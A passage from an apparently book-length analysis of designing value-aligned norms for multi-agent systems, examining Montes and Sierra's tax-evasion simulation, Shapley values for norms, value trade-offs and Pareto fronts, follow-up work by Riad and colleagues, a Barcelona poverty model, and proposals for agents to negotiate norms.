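| Second | 30 | 38 | 54 | 51 |
| Middle | 50 | 51 | 92 | 62 |
| Fourth | 70 | 65 | 54 | 80 |
| Richest | 90 | 76 | 44 | 53 |

As one would expect, the equality norms set similar tax rates, so richer agents pay more in absolute terms, while most groups get back similar amounts. The wealth gaps shrink in each round without the groups changing rank. Montes and Sierra explain the moderate rates as a compromise, because moving too little money leaves the gaps open and moving too much makes the richer groups the poorer ones. An alignment of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025, so by the end almost everyone owns nearly the same amount.

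However, most of the evaders end up as the richest agents. They are too few to worsen the Gini index much, and the equality score does not depend on which agents are rich.

### What evasion costs under the equality norms

Whether it makes sense for evaders to come out on top depends on what the fine is a percentage *of*. The 2022 paper describes a caught evader's payment as the evaded tax "plus the additional fraction given by fine", which could mean a fraction of the agent's wealth or a fraction of the tax. For an agent in the middle group, where the tax is 26 per cent of wealth, the two readings give very different results:

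| | Payment if caught | Average payment per round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | – | 26% of wealth |
| Evader, fine as a share of wealth | 26% + 61% = 87% | 0.44 × 87% = 38% |
| Evader, fine as a share of the tax | 26% × 1.61 = 42% | 0.44 × 42% = 18% |

On the first reading, an evader pays far more than an honest agent and should become poor. On the second reading, it pays about 30 per cent less than an honest agent and still collects its full share of the fund, so it should become rich, as most of the evaders did.

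The fairness score of the equality norms also suggests that the fine is a share of the tax rather than of wealth. The score is −0.28, which means that about 36 per cent of the evaders finish in the poorest group. If the fine were a share of wealth, an evader caught in the last round would lose between 81 and 96 per cent of its wealth. Nearly everyone else is close to the average by then, so it would certainly finish among the poorest, even with its share of the fund. The authority catches 44 per cent of evaders in any round, so at least 44 per cent would be in the poorest group and the score could not be lower than −0.12. With ten evaders in each of 500 simulations, the gap is too large to be explained by chance. If the fine is a share of the tax, a caught evader loses roughly a third to a half of its wealth and can stay out of the poorest group if it had become rich enough.

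The 2021 version also suggests a share of the tax, since Montes and Sierra write there that a caught evader pays the evaded taxes "plus some additional percentage". They have published their Python code under an open licence, so readers who want to rely on the exact figures can check the formula there.

### Fairness by trapping evaders

The fairness norms put about 96 per cent of the evaders in the poorest group, in a way few people would have thought of.

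An evader that starts in the middle group with 50 pays no tax if the authority doesn't catch it in the first round. It receives about 61 from the fund and has about 111, which makes it one of the richest agents. The tax on the richest group is 66 per cent. If the authority catches the evader in the next round, the tax plus a fine of 56 per cent of the tax comes to 103 per cent of its wealth, so it loses everything. It then receives about 13 from the fund, the share of each member of the richest group, and falls into the poorest group. That group receives only 2 per cent of the fund, so the evader can expect about 3 per round. It has almost no tax to evade and almost no income to rebuild with. At a detection rate of 45 per cent, only about one evader in 400 gets through ten rounds without being caught.

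Montes and Sierra explain the result somewhat differently. Because the fine and the detection rate are close to those under the equality norms, they conclude that the main cause is redistribution, which takes money from the groups that contain undetected evaders and gives it to the middle, where most agents are honest. Redistribution surely contributes, but if the fine is a share of the tax, similar percentages produce very different penalties. A caught evader in the richest group loses 43 per cent of its wealth under the equality norms and all of it under the fairness norms.

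The trap also catches at least 30 law-abiding agents, because the poorest group always has 40 members and there are only 10 evaders. The wealth of honest agents elsewhere fluctuates sharply. An agent that rises from 50 to 92 in the first round counts as rich in the second, pays 66 per cent in tax, and drops back to about 44. None of this affects the fairness score, which depends only on where the evaders are at the end.

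The norms for both values keep the trap, since the poorest group receives 2 per cent and pays a tax of 2 per cent, but they spread money more evenly among everyone else. Montes and Sierra find these norms the hardest to interpret. Because the fine of 77 per cent is the highest of the three, they suggest that these norms rely more on fines, which hurt only evaders. However, the detection rate is the lowest, so the average fine per round is 24 per cent of the evaded tax, compared with 27 per cent under the equality norms and 25 per cent under the fairness norms. Punishment becomes rarer but more drastic. With these tax rates, a caught evader outside the poorest group loses all, or practically all, of its wealth.

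### A society that cannot be deterred

Montes and Sierra fixed the agents' behaviour to focus on the search, and they describe the choice of 10 evaders as arbitrary. Because the evaders always evade and the other 190 agents always pay, the simulation can test how well norms move money around, but not whether they change behaviour.

The limits on the norms make the gap wider than it looks. If the fine is a share of the tax, an evader pays on average

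(chance of being caught) × (1 + fine) × tax.

With detection at no more than 50 per cent and the fine at no more than 100 per cent, an evader's expected payment can never exceed 0.5 × 2 × tax, which equals the tax itself. In any given round, evasion therefore breaks even under the harshest norms the program could try and is profitable under any milder ones. An evader can expect to pay 71 per cent of what an honest agent would under the equality norms, at most 70 per cent under the fairness norms, and at most 55 per cent under the norms for both.

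Suppose the 190 honest agents could choose, and cared only about their expected wealth in the current round. All of them would evade. Under the equality norms, the fund would then take in about 71 per cent of the tax due, from agents picked by chance, and the lottery of who gets caught would open new gaps in each round. The 0.95 depends on agents that never do this sum. (A far-sighted agent might still pay under the fairness norms, for fear of the trap, but the model has no such agents either.)

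Zosh and colleagues searched for good sanctions in a simulation where agents learn how to use a shared resource, and found that the best sanctions depended on how the agents learn and on what happens to the fines. When policy makers could redistribute the fines, draconian sanctions emerged. When they could not, a planner arrived at graduated sanctions, but only if the agents made decisions by drawing on similar situations. Adopting the solution that theory recommends for perfectly rational agents could mean missing substantial gains in welfare. A designer who gets the agents' psychology wrong may therefore choose the wrong norms even after a thorough search.

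### How good is "optimal"?

The search stops as soon as a candidate scores above 0.9. The equality and fairness norms both passed that threshold, so they meet the designer's standard, but better ones may exist. The search for norms that promote both values never reached 0.9, so it must have stopped because it had ceased to improve or run out of generations. Better norms may exist here too, because a genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best candidate.

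For equality, the difference probably matters little. Among law-abiding agents, a flat tax of 30 per cent with equal shares for all would shrink every gap in wealth by 30 per cent a round, leaving less than 3 per cent of the original gap after ten rounds. This simple rule would therefore do about as well for 190 of the 200 agents. The second group's rate of 29 per cent and the middle group's 26 per cent are more likely accidents of the search, which did not favour simpler rates, than differences with a deep reason behind them. A host that had to defend its norms in public would be better off with the simple rule.

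The fairness score is a more serious weakness. It rises as evaders get poorer, so the program found norms that impoverished them. Many people who call a tax system fair mean that everyone pays what they owe, which the score does not measure. If every evader settled its debts in full and then prospered, fairness would be at its minimum. A score based on the proportion of evaded tax that the authority recovers would be closer to the ordinary meaning and would not favor norms that trap evaders in poverty.

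The fairness score is also hard to use in practice, because calculating it requires a list of all evaders, including those nobody has caught. The simulation has that list, but a real tax authority would not. A host could therefore optimise norms for fairness in a simulation and then have no way to check whether they worked in reality.

The equality score is easier to transfer, since tax authorities routinely monitor income. Montes and Sierra cite this to defend their choice to score the society as a whole, as a policy maker with a target would, and to ignore how the society reaches that target.

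In the 2021 version, Montes and Sierra classify their approach as "off-line", meaning that the designer sets the norms before the system runs. They add that off-line design cannot successfully regulate open systems, which are where a host most needs norms. A host could rerun the search whenever the membership changes, but would need an up-to-date model of the members each time.

### More values, looser limits

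Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, reused the tax society to pursue several values at once. Their program, NOVA, keeps the score for each value separate, because multiplying the scores into one number forces the designer to decide in advance how values trade off. It looks for all the candidates that no other candidate beats on one value without losing on another, and the simulated citizens then vote on which of these to adopt. One experiment used five values, some of them selfish, such as the richest group's wish for as large a share of the total wealth as possible.

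For equality and fairness alone, Riad and colleagues report norms that score 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. They conclude that NOVA did better than the separate searches of 2021, but the comparison is unsound. They state the same limits as the original model, yet their winning norms catch 92 per cent of evaders, where the limit is 50, and the redistribution shares add up to 276 per cent of the fund. The program may rescale the shares before paying them out, but the detection rate alone makes the task much easier than the original. They also list the fairness score of the original equality norms as 0 instead of −0.28. Keeping the values apart is still a good idea, but these results do not measure how much it helps.

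### From the toy to Barcelona

IIIA-CSIC, the research institute where Montes and Sierra worked, has tried to apply the approach to real policy. *Methodology*, a page on its poverty project, describes a plan to follow their framework in a model of aporophobia, the philosopher Adela Cortina's word for the rejection of poor people.

The first experimental results came from Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* They simulated four months in the lives of 100 residents of four Barcelona districts. City statistics supplied the distributions of characteristics such as age, income and rent, and charities supplied data on homeless people and others missing from the official records.

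Unlike the taxpayers, these agents make decisions. Each has needs, such as food, shelter, financial security and friendship, which grow more urgent until the agent acts on them. When an agent is free to choose, it scores each available action. For each need, it multiplies how far the action would satisfy the need by how urgent the need is and how much the agent cares about that kind of need. It then adds up the results and takes the action with the highest score. A hungry agent will usually go to the grocery shop if it can pay.

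The six norms come from Spanish and local rules in force or under discussion. With the help of specialised charities, the researchers labelled three as non-discriminatory: unemployment benefit, a minimum income and housing for homeless people. They labelled the other three as discriminatory against the poor: fines for sleeping in the street or for petty crime, prison for those who cannot pay such a fine, and eviction of bankrupt tenants. Six norms make only 64 combinations, so the program could run each combination ten times and needed no search algorithm.

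The three supportive norms together gave the lowest Gini index, 0.405. Having every norm except unemployment benefit gave the highest, 0.600. Unemployment benefit was also the only norm that reduced inequality on its own, and it cut the share of bankrupt agents from 24 per cent to 8. The minimum income and the housing norm, each alone, raised the Gini index by about 3.5 per cent, but this is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. If the rise is real, anyone who had selected norms by declared support would have missed it, because both norms seem to promote equality.

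Aguilera and colleagues take the results as evidence of a link between discriminatory rules and inequality. Part of that link is simple arithmetic, because a fine takes money from agents that have little and a benefit gives them some. It would have been very surprising if the Gini index had moved the other way. The more informative findings are about how large the effects are and how the rules interact. For example, prison for unpaid fines raised inequality by 18 per cent, while the fine itself hardly changed it.

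The model also assumes that every agent knows the rules and always follows them, and that the authorities apply them without error. The agents can choose where to spend the evening, but they cannot break a rule, even if the penalty is small, so this model, like the tax society, does not test deterrence. The researchers call their model a proof of concept and say it still needs, among other things, better population data, more policies and measures other than wealth.

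The program kept the monthly benefits fixed, at 700 for unemployment and 735 for the minimum income, and did not search for better amounts or optimise anything else. IIIA-CSIC's *Strategy* leaves optimisation to the third stage of the project, which is to find the best levels for norms of social solidarity, and plans a comparison of Barcelona with Johannesburg and New York.

Follow-up work has moved away from the Gini index. Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, focus on what people are actually able to do and be. This approach treats homelessness as a lack of opportunities as well as a lack of shelter. *Barriers to Healthcare* (2025) likewise uses simulated agents to evaluate policies by the opportunities they give homeless people who need medical care. Such measures are closer to what charities and officials care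 about, but the designer has to define more.

Montes later worked on the missing incentives. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) presents a language for describing rules and a program that turns them into a game, in which each player's best move depends on the rules and on the other players. Standard game theory then predicts how likely each outcome is, and the designer scores the outcomes by the values as before. In such a game, a tax evader can stop evading when it is no longer profitable.

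## Which norm does the work, and what happens when values conflict

A search over norms returns a list of numbers and a score, but neither shows which norm produced the result. A host that wants to explain its tax code, or drop the parts that achieve nothing, has to work this out separately. It also needs to know how norms chosen for one value affect the others. Montes and Sierra propose a measure for each purpose and test both on the tax society.

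### Sharing out the credit

Credit is hard to divide when norms depend on each other. Suppose the second-hand market has one rule that makes buyers report late parcels and another that fines late sellers. The host scores honesty under each combination:

| Rules in force | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Reporting only | 0.3 |
| Fine only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The fine has no effect by itself, because the host never learns who was late. If buyers already report late parcels, adding the fine raises the score by 0.5.

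The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this problem for people who earn money together and want to divide it fairly. His method averages how much each member adds on joining the group, over every possible order of joining. Applied to the two rules, if reporting comes first, it adds 0.1 and the fine then adds 0.5. If the fine comes first, it adds 0 and reporting then adds 0.6. The averages, called Shapley values, are 0.35 for reporting and 0.25 for the fine. They add up to 0.6, the whole improvement from having neither rule to having both.

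For a norm *i* and a value *v*, the definition is

φᵢ(*v*) = average over all orders of [ Algn(earlier norms and *i*, *v*) − Algn(earlier norms, *v*) ].

Shapley's method is the only one that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total, a member that never adds anything gets nothing, and two members that always add the same amount get equal shares. The fourth property is that when the same members play two games, each member's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the separate games. Montes and Sierra find this last property of little use for norms because it helps only when a designer combines values by adding their scores, and Montes and Sierra multiply the scores.

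To decide whether to drop a norm, a host should compare the complete set of norms with and without it, not rely on the norm's Shapley value. The fine's Shapley value is 0.25, but dropping the fine while reporting stays in force would mean a loss of 0.5.

### Switching a norm off

The tax society always has some tax rate, even if the rate is zero, so a norm cannot be missing. Montes and Sierra instead switch a norm off by giving it the settings of a baseline normative system, chosen so that the society never changes. In the baseline, nobody pays tax, each wealth group would get a fifth of the fund, and the authority neither catches nor fines anyone. Because no money enters the fund, everyone keeps what they had.

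Four norms that can each be on or off make 16 combinations, and the program simulates all of them. Twenty norms would make more than a million combinations.

With this baseline, the Shapley values divide the progress from the starting society to the final one. Montes and Sierra require a baseline that leaves the society unchanged in every run, but they have no general method for finding one. A market whose members trade on their own may not have such a baseline, because it changes under any settings.

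These are the Shapley values for the three sets of norms that the search found:

| | Norms for equality | Norms for fairness | Norms for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| *Sum* | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| *Alignment of the baseline* | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| *Alignment of the norms* | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

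### Does the tax make the society equal?

The four values in the equality column add up to 0.61, the rise from 0.34 to 0.95. The tax accounts for more than four fifths of that rise. Montes and Sierra conclude that the wealth distribution narrows as soon as the authority has collected the taxes. In the 2021 version, they add that paying the money back in roughly equal shares only raises everyone's wealth by about the same amount.

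This explanation is mistaken because smaller gaps between agents do not necessarily lower the Gini index, which divides those gaps by average wealth. For example, a 20 per cent tax leaves the four agents who own 10, 20, 30 and 40 with 8, 16, 24 and 32. The gaps and the average shrink by the same proportion, so the Gini index stays at 0.25. It falls to 0.20 only when each agent gets 5 back. The tax rates that the search found have nearly the same effect. If everybody pays, the Gini index of the five groups' average wealth falls from 0.32 to 0.31 when the authority collects the tax, and to 0.21 when it pays the money out.

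Redistribution scores only 0.03 because of the baseline. With redistribution switched off, the fund is still paid out, but in equal fifths instead of the winning shares. The two are not very different, so the 0.03 measures a small adjustment. Switching off the tax empties the fund, so the tax's score includes the effect of paying the money out as well as collecting it. A host that kept the money because of the 0.03 would lose nearly all of the first round's fall in inequality.

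The average also understates the effect of detection, which Montes and Sierra describe as having little or no effect, because detection comes before the tax in half of the possible orders, when there is nothing to evade. If the fine is a share of the evaded tax, the published figures imply that removing detection from the complete set of equality norms would cause a loss of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, not 0.07.

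### When contributions cancel out

The fairness norms depend on one another much more. If they had no effect until all four were in force, each would get a quarter of 1.52, or 0.38. Redistribution, detection and the fine each get slightly more than that. The differences among these three are too small to interpret, since the 2021 version gives 0.41 for the fine instead of 0.42. The tax gets half as much as the others, because without detection it makes evaders richer and reduces fairness.

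A normative system is monotone if adding a norm never lowers the alignment, whichever norms are already active. No contribution is then negative, so a norm's Shapley value, which averages its contributions, can be zero only if the norm never changes the alignment. Without monotonicity, a norm can also have a Shapley value of zero because it raises the alignment in some combinations and lowers it as much in others. Montes and Sierra tested every combination and found that only the equality norms are monotone.

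The tax's value of 0.00 in the last column therefore does not mean that the tax has no effect. If the fine is a share of the evaded tax, nothing happens in this society without a tax, so removing it from the complete set would return the alignment from 0.66 to −0.22, a loss of 0.88. The tax comes last in a quarter of the orders and adds 0.88 in each of them. For its contributions to average zero, it must lower the alignment by about 0.29 on average in the rest, which is plausible because a tax without detection enriches the evaders.

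The zero may also be a misprint. The values in that column add up to 0.83, but the paper's check gives their sum as 0.88, which matches the rise from −0.22 to 0.66. Rounding four numbers to two decimals can explain only about 0.02 of the 0.05 difference, so at least one of the printed values is probably wrong.

### What norms for one value do to another

Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle, with values that tend to support each other side by side and values that tend to clash on opposite sides. Benevolence sits opposite power and achievement. Montes and Sierra measure such relations under a particular set of norms, calling values *compatible to degree d* if the norms' alignment with each value is at least *d*. The highest such *d* is the lowest of the alignment scores.

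To see how compatible equality and fairness are, they scored each set of norms on the values it was not optimised for:

| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Best for the combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Equality and fairness have a compatibility degree of −0.28 under the equality norms, 0.60 under the fairness norms and 0.71 under the norms for both. In the conference talk *Machines that now what matters*, Sierra (2025) still summed up the result by saying that promoting fairness leads to equality but promoting equality does not lead to fairness.

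That summary needs some qualification. The equality norms also raise fairness, from −0.59 to −0.28, though the result is still poor. But the combined score falls from −0.22 to −0.26, because more equality lowers it when fairness is negative. A host that looked only at the combined score would therefore reject norms that improve both values. The fairness norms reach 0.60 on equality partly by impoverishing law-abiding agents, which few people would call a benefit of fairness. Most of these agents end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

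A low score in this table also does not prove that two values conflict. The search for equality norms did not use the fairness score, so it could return norms that scored badly on fairness even if others would have scored as well on equality and much better on fairness. In principle the two formulas hardly conflict. Fairness depends only on which agents are in the poorest group, so if every evader owned 49 and everyone else owned 50, the society would score almost 1 on both. It is unclear whether the available norms can produce such a society.

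### Raising the lower score

One way to look for a compromise is to search for the norms whose worst score is as high as possible:

*N*‡ = the normative system that maximises the minimum, over all values *v*, of Algn(*N*, *v*).

Montes and Sierra ran the same genetic algorithm with this target and found norms that score 0.74 on both values. Compared with the norms optimised for the combined score, these raise the lower score by 0.03 but lower fairness by 0.14. Montes and Sierra concede that one could call this not much of an improvement.

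The program averages each value over all runs and then takes the minimum of those averages. This order can change the score. If half the runs end with an equality of 1 and a fairness of 0, and the other half end with an equality of 0 and a fairness of 1, both averages are 0.5. The norms therefore score 0.5, although no single run achieved both values. If the program took the minimum in each run first and then averaged the results, the same norms would score 0.

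The new norms also set the harshest terms for evaders. They catch 45 per cent of them and fine them 85 per cent, compared with 31 per cent and 77 per cent under the norms for the combined score. Yet fairness is lower, with about 87 per cent of evaders ending up in the poorest group, compared with 94 per cent. Montes and Sierra take this as further evidence that rules aimed only at evaders are not what pushes them into that group.

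The tax rates suggest a more specific reason, again if the fine is a share of the evaded tax. These are the percentages of its wealth that a caught evader owes in each group:

| Group | Norms for the combined score | Norms that raise the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 4% | 7% |
| Second | 140% | 111% |
| Middle | 99% | 137% |
| Fourth | 115% | 61% |
| Richest | 104% | 107% |

An evader charged more than 100 per cent of its wealth loses everything, so under the norms for the combined score, practically every caught evader outside the poorest group is left with nothing. The norms that raise the lower score tax the fourth group at only 33 per cent, so an evader caught there keeps about two fifths of its wealth even with the higher fine. In the other groups, the higher fine takes little or nothing more from caught evaders, who have already lost everything.

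The society under these norms splits into two clusters, one above and one below a wealth of 50, with all the evaders in the lower one. Each cluster is narrow, which keeps the Gini index fairly low. But a designer who chose equality as a value may not have wanted two classes.

### Several values and several groups

Maximising the lower score still produces a single answer, so the designer never sees the alternatives. Another approach is to keep every set of norms that might reasonably be the best. One set *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. The scores of the sets that no other set dominates form the *Pareto front*. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) states, for decision policies in general, that improving one objective from any point on the front necessarily worsens another.

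All four norms found so far dominate the baseline, but none dominates another. Their scores on equality and fairness are (0.95, −0.28), (0.60, 0.93), (0.71, 0.88) and (0.74, 0.74). They are only candidates for the Pareto front, since a better search might find norms that dominate them. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing the true front is generally intractable in complex problems, so researchers settle for a finite approximation.

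Riad and colleagues approximated the front for a tax society in which different groups want different things. They kept the original wealth groups and norms but let the number of evaders vary at random. The government wants equality and the middle group wants fairness. The richest group wants the largest possible share of all wealth, the fourth group wants the largest gain from the common fund, and the poorest group wants a low tax rate for itself. They gave the second-poorest group no value of its own, to see how other groups' values affect it.

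They compared four evolutionary algorithms, called NSGA-II, SPEA2, MOEA/DD and MOMBI2. Like the genetic algorithm of Montes and Sierra, these breed new candidates from good ones, but they return a whole set of trade-offs. Each algorithm ran 30 times on equality and fairness alone and 30 times on all five values. One measure of success was hypervolume, which is larger when the trade-offs found lie further from the worst possible scores:

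| Algorithm | Average hypervolume, two values | Average hypervolume, five values |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.322 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.343 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.386 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 0.378 |

With two values, the top three algorithms are statistically tied and MOMBI2 fails almost completely. With five, MOMBI2 and MOEA/DD tie for the best result and NSGA-II comes last. MOEA/DD is clearly ahead for five values on a second measure, the distance from the best front found by any algorithm. A designer who tries only one algorithm may therefore conclude that two values conflict when the search has missed the norms that serve both.

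In an earlier version of the paper, Riad and colleagues list the norms that did best on each of the five values. In that version, they calculate fairness as twice the number of evaders in the poorest group, minus one, so it can go up to 7.

| Best for | Equality | Fairness | Richest group's share of wealth | Fourth group's gain, as a share of the fund | Tax on the poorest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
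| Equality | 1.00 | 6.5 | 20% | 61% | 1% |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 7.0 | 32% | 44% | 0% |
| Richest group's wealth | −0.60 | 6.9 | 100% | 53% | 98% |
| Fourth group's gain | −0.49 | 2.8 | 86% | 105% | 0% |
| Low tax on the poorest | −0.23 | 6.2 | 65% | 104% | 0% |

(The gain can exceed 100 per cent, presumably because the fund grows by 5 per cent before the payout.)

Equality conflicts most sharply with the richest group's wish. In the last row, the poorest group pays no tax, as it asked, but the society ends up far less equal than it started, and almost the whole fund goes to the fourth group. A low tax rate was therefore a bad proxy for the interests of the poor. Taxing the poorest group at a low rate is also compatible with equality, since the norms in the first row tax that group at 1 per cent and make everyone almost exactly equal.

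When only equality and fairness were optimised, the norms that were best for fairness also scored 0.9999 on equality. Riad and colleagues explain that there are too few evaders for their poverty to affect the Gini index much. This supports the view that the two formulas barely conflict, but that may not hold under the original limits on enforcement, which the norms printed in the later version exceed. An evader that escapes detection keeps money that others hand over, so near-perfect equality requires catching nearly all evaders or having very few of them.

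### Someone has to choose a point

A front excludes norms that are worse in every respect, but it does not determine which of the remaining norms to adopt. Riad and colleagues leave that choice to decision-makers in the earlier version and to a vote of the simulated citizens in the later one. For five values, the vote selected norms that score 0.76 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. These norms tax the poorest group at 71 per cent, the highest rate of any group.

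A designer could instead give each value a weight and add up the scores. For the four sets of norms in the original tax society, the result depends on the weight of equality, with fairness getting the remainder:

| Weight of equality | Winning norms |
|---|---|
| Below 31% | Best for fairness |
| 31% to 82% | Best for the combined score |
| 82% to 83% | Those that raise the lower score |
| Above 83% | Best for equality |

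The norms that raise the lower score are best only within a range about half a percentage point wide, but someone who wants to protect whichever value is doing worst would still choose them. Both procedures are reasonable, and no further simulation can show which is right, because choosing between them is a judgment about how much a loss on one value matters.

Adding more values makes the choice harder, since a set of norms escapes domination as soon as it does best on any one of them. Montes gives an example with two fishers, Alice and Bob, who compete for fishing spots. They can fight over a spot, give it to whoever gets there first, or let Alice announce a spot in advance and keep it if she goes there. Alice estimates how well each rule serves five values as Bob understands them, among them equality, achievement and benevolence. None of the three rules dominates another, so she adds up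 the scores with equal weights:

| Rule | Bob's estimated score for achievement | Total over five values | Total if achievement counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight over the spot | 0.09 | −0.57 | −0.48 |
| First to arrive | 0.19 | −0.73 | −0.54 |
| Alice announces | −0.87 | 0.13 | −0.74 |

With equal weights, Alice's announcement rule looks best for Bob. If his own success matters twice as much to him as each of the other values, it is the worst of the three. Montes presents the equal weights only as an example and leaves open how to combine values.

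Learning the weights from people's behaviour narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* compares the front for all candidate weights with a smaller one containing only the policies suited to the groups it found in the society. This works if each group can have its own policy, but a society with a single tax code still has to choose between the groups.

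The weights also matter when norms conflict. This cannot happen in the tax society, because each norm governs a different part of the round. But in the second-hand market, an agent's host may require it to show its owner's real name while its employer forbids it. No choice, including doing nothing, then satisfies every norm. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* treats this as a separate problem from balancing values. In its architecture, a function takes the conflicting norms, the values and the situation, and produces rules about which norm overrides which, so that at least one acceptable action remains. If the host's norm serves honesty and the employer's serves privacy, somebody still has to decide how much each value counts before the function can determine which norm takes priority.

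## Who writes the norms: designers, algorithms or the agents themselves

In most of the examples so far, the host or a designer working for the host has decided how much each value counts. A host can also draw up norms together with the people they affect, or have a program outside the system search for norms. Some researchers would rather give the job to the agents that have to follow the norms.

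### Human designers

In value-sensitive design, designers find out which values matter to the people a technology will affect and build the technology to serve those values. In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues apply this idea to systems where people and software interact only through messages, and where an action takes effect only if it complies with the rules. Their example is Easyrider, an imaginary website for train tickets. A railway company owns the site, an engineer builds it, and passengers and travel agencies use it. The travel agencies are software agents that sell to the passengers.

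Noriega and colleagues offer eleven heuristics for getting the values of all these parties into the rules. Suppose passengers want flexibility:

1. The passengers explain what flexibility means in practice, such as being able to buy a ticket at the last minute.
2. The engineer turns this into something the system can contain. It may be a norm (passengers can buy and return tickets until five minutes before departure), a facility (ticket machines at the station) or information for users.
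3. The parties agree on a measure and a threshold. Here, late purchases should make up more than 10 per cent of sales.
4. If the results disappoint them, they go back through the steps and revise their choices.

This takes time and needs participants who can say what they want, but it does not require access to the travel agencies' code. It also lets passengers correct a bad definition before anyone programs it. In the tax society, by contrast, nobody asked the taxpayers whether fairness meant that evaders should be poor.

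The method can fail because some parties have more say than others. The owner makes the final decision, and residents of the towns along the line take no part in the process, although the trains affect them too. When the parties cannot agree, Noriega and colleagues suggest remedies that include simpler measures and lower thresholds. A railway that misses its 10 per cent target could therefore lower the target to 5 per cent and then meet it.

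In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza propose three measures that make such compromises easier to see. In their example of a city's water policy, effectiveness is how far the policy meets its goals, such as lower water use per person. Adequacy takes costs into account. Acceptability combines the two from one party's point of view, so a policy that saves a lot of water can still be unacceptable to the households that pay for it.

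### Algorithms outside the system

A search program, like those that set the tax society's norms, can compare far more sets of norms than a committee could. But any flaw in its formulas for the values or in its model of the agents carries over into the norms it chooses.

Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, object that norm-synthesis programs revise norms to serve the system's goals, even if some agents can then no longer reach their own. One program they describe resolves a conflict by checking what the agents did just before it and forbidding one of them to repeat its action. An agent with a good reason for the action has no way to object.

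### Agents that judge norms by their values

In 2023, Montes and three colleagues, Nardine Osman, Carles Sierra and Marija Slavkovik, proposed that the agents should align the norms with values themselves. The designer gives each agent a set of values, with a measurable goal for each, and the means to draft norms and predict their effects. The designer does not write the norms. A longer draft of the proposal by Montes sets out what each agent does when somebody suggests a change:

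1. It models the situation under the new norms as a game.
2. It predicts the outcome, for example by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing only its own.
3. It scores the predicted outcome on each of its values.
4. It compares the scores with its priorities and decides whether to support the change.

Suppose an agent in the second-hand market proposes that the host hold each buyer's money until the goods arrive. A seller's agent predicts that sellers will deliver, because a seller who keeps the goods would get nothing, and it gives this outcome a high score for honesty. It gives a lower score for financial security, because honest sellers would have to wait for their money. Whether the agent supports the norm depends on which value it ranks higher.

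The group then has to agree on norms. Montes and colleagues suggest voting, negotiation or an exchange of arguments, without settling on one. They expect the agreed norms to conflict with some agents' values but to represent those of the group overall. In the longer draft, Montes adds that agents whose values differ greatly might not agree on any norms.

The last of the four steps is flawed in the draft because an agent measures how similar the scores are to its priorities. If its priorities are 0.9 for equality and 0.1 for fairness, norms that score 0.9 and 0.1 match them perfectly, while norms that score 1 on both values match them less well, although they are better. The 2023 paper avoids this by setting a threshold for each value. An agent that gives equality high priority requires a very low Gini index, and a result better than the threshold does not count against the norms.

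Problems with prediction are harder to fix. A game can have several equilibria, such as all drivers keeping left and all drivers keeping right, so an agent cannot tell from the equilibria alone which pattern will arise. It also has to know the other agents' preferences, and in an open system it has no more access than the host to the preferences of strangers' agents.

Norms were also attractive partly because they suited a host that cannot access the agents' internals, but this proposal needs agents with values built in. Outside owners would give their agents whatever goals they chose, and some of those goals would be purely selfish. If most agents in the market represented sellers, for example, they might vote to abolish refunds.

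### A vote on the tax norms

The following vote is a made-up illustration, but the scores behind it come from the tax society. Three agents have to choose among the four sets of norms that the searches found. They agree on what equality and fairness mean. One gives equality a weight of 0.9, another 0.5 and another 0.1, and each gives the remaining weight to fairness. Each agent multiplies the norms' two alignment scores by its weights and adds the results:

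| Norms | Equality agent (0.9) | Balanced agent (0.5) | Fairness agent (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for equality | 0.83 | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| Best for fairness | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Best for the combined score | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Those that raise the lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Each of the three agents has a different favourite among the four sets of norms, so a vote for favourites ends in a three-way tie. Pairwise votes break the tie, because the norms for the combined score beat each of the other three sets by two votes to one. One pair of agents prefers them to the fairness norms, and a different pair prefers them to the other two sets.

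In the longer draft, Montes describes the result of such a process through an imaginary "socially equivalent agent". This agent takes no part in the negotiation, but the agreed norms are the best possible ones for its values. Montes calls these the social values of the community, and they need not be the values of any real member. Montes leaves open whether such an agent always exists and whether there is only one.

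In the made-up vote, the agreed norms fit the balanced agent and any other agent that gives equality a weight between 31 and 82 per cent. Someone who saw only those norms could not tell whether this society cared twice as much about fairness as about equality, or four times as much about equality as about fairness. A longer list of norms to choose from would narrow the range.

If talks fail and the society keeps the baseline, in which nobody pays tax, no weighting of the two values makes that the best option, since all four sets of norms beat the baseline on both. Inventing an agent with some other goal that the baseline serves best would reveal nothing about the community, because the goal would have been chosen to fit the result.

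### Who sets the rules for voting

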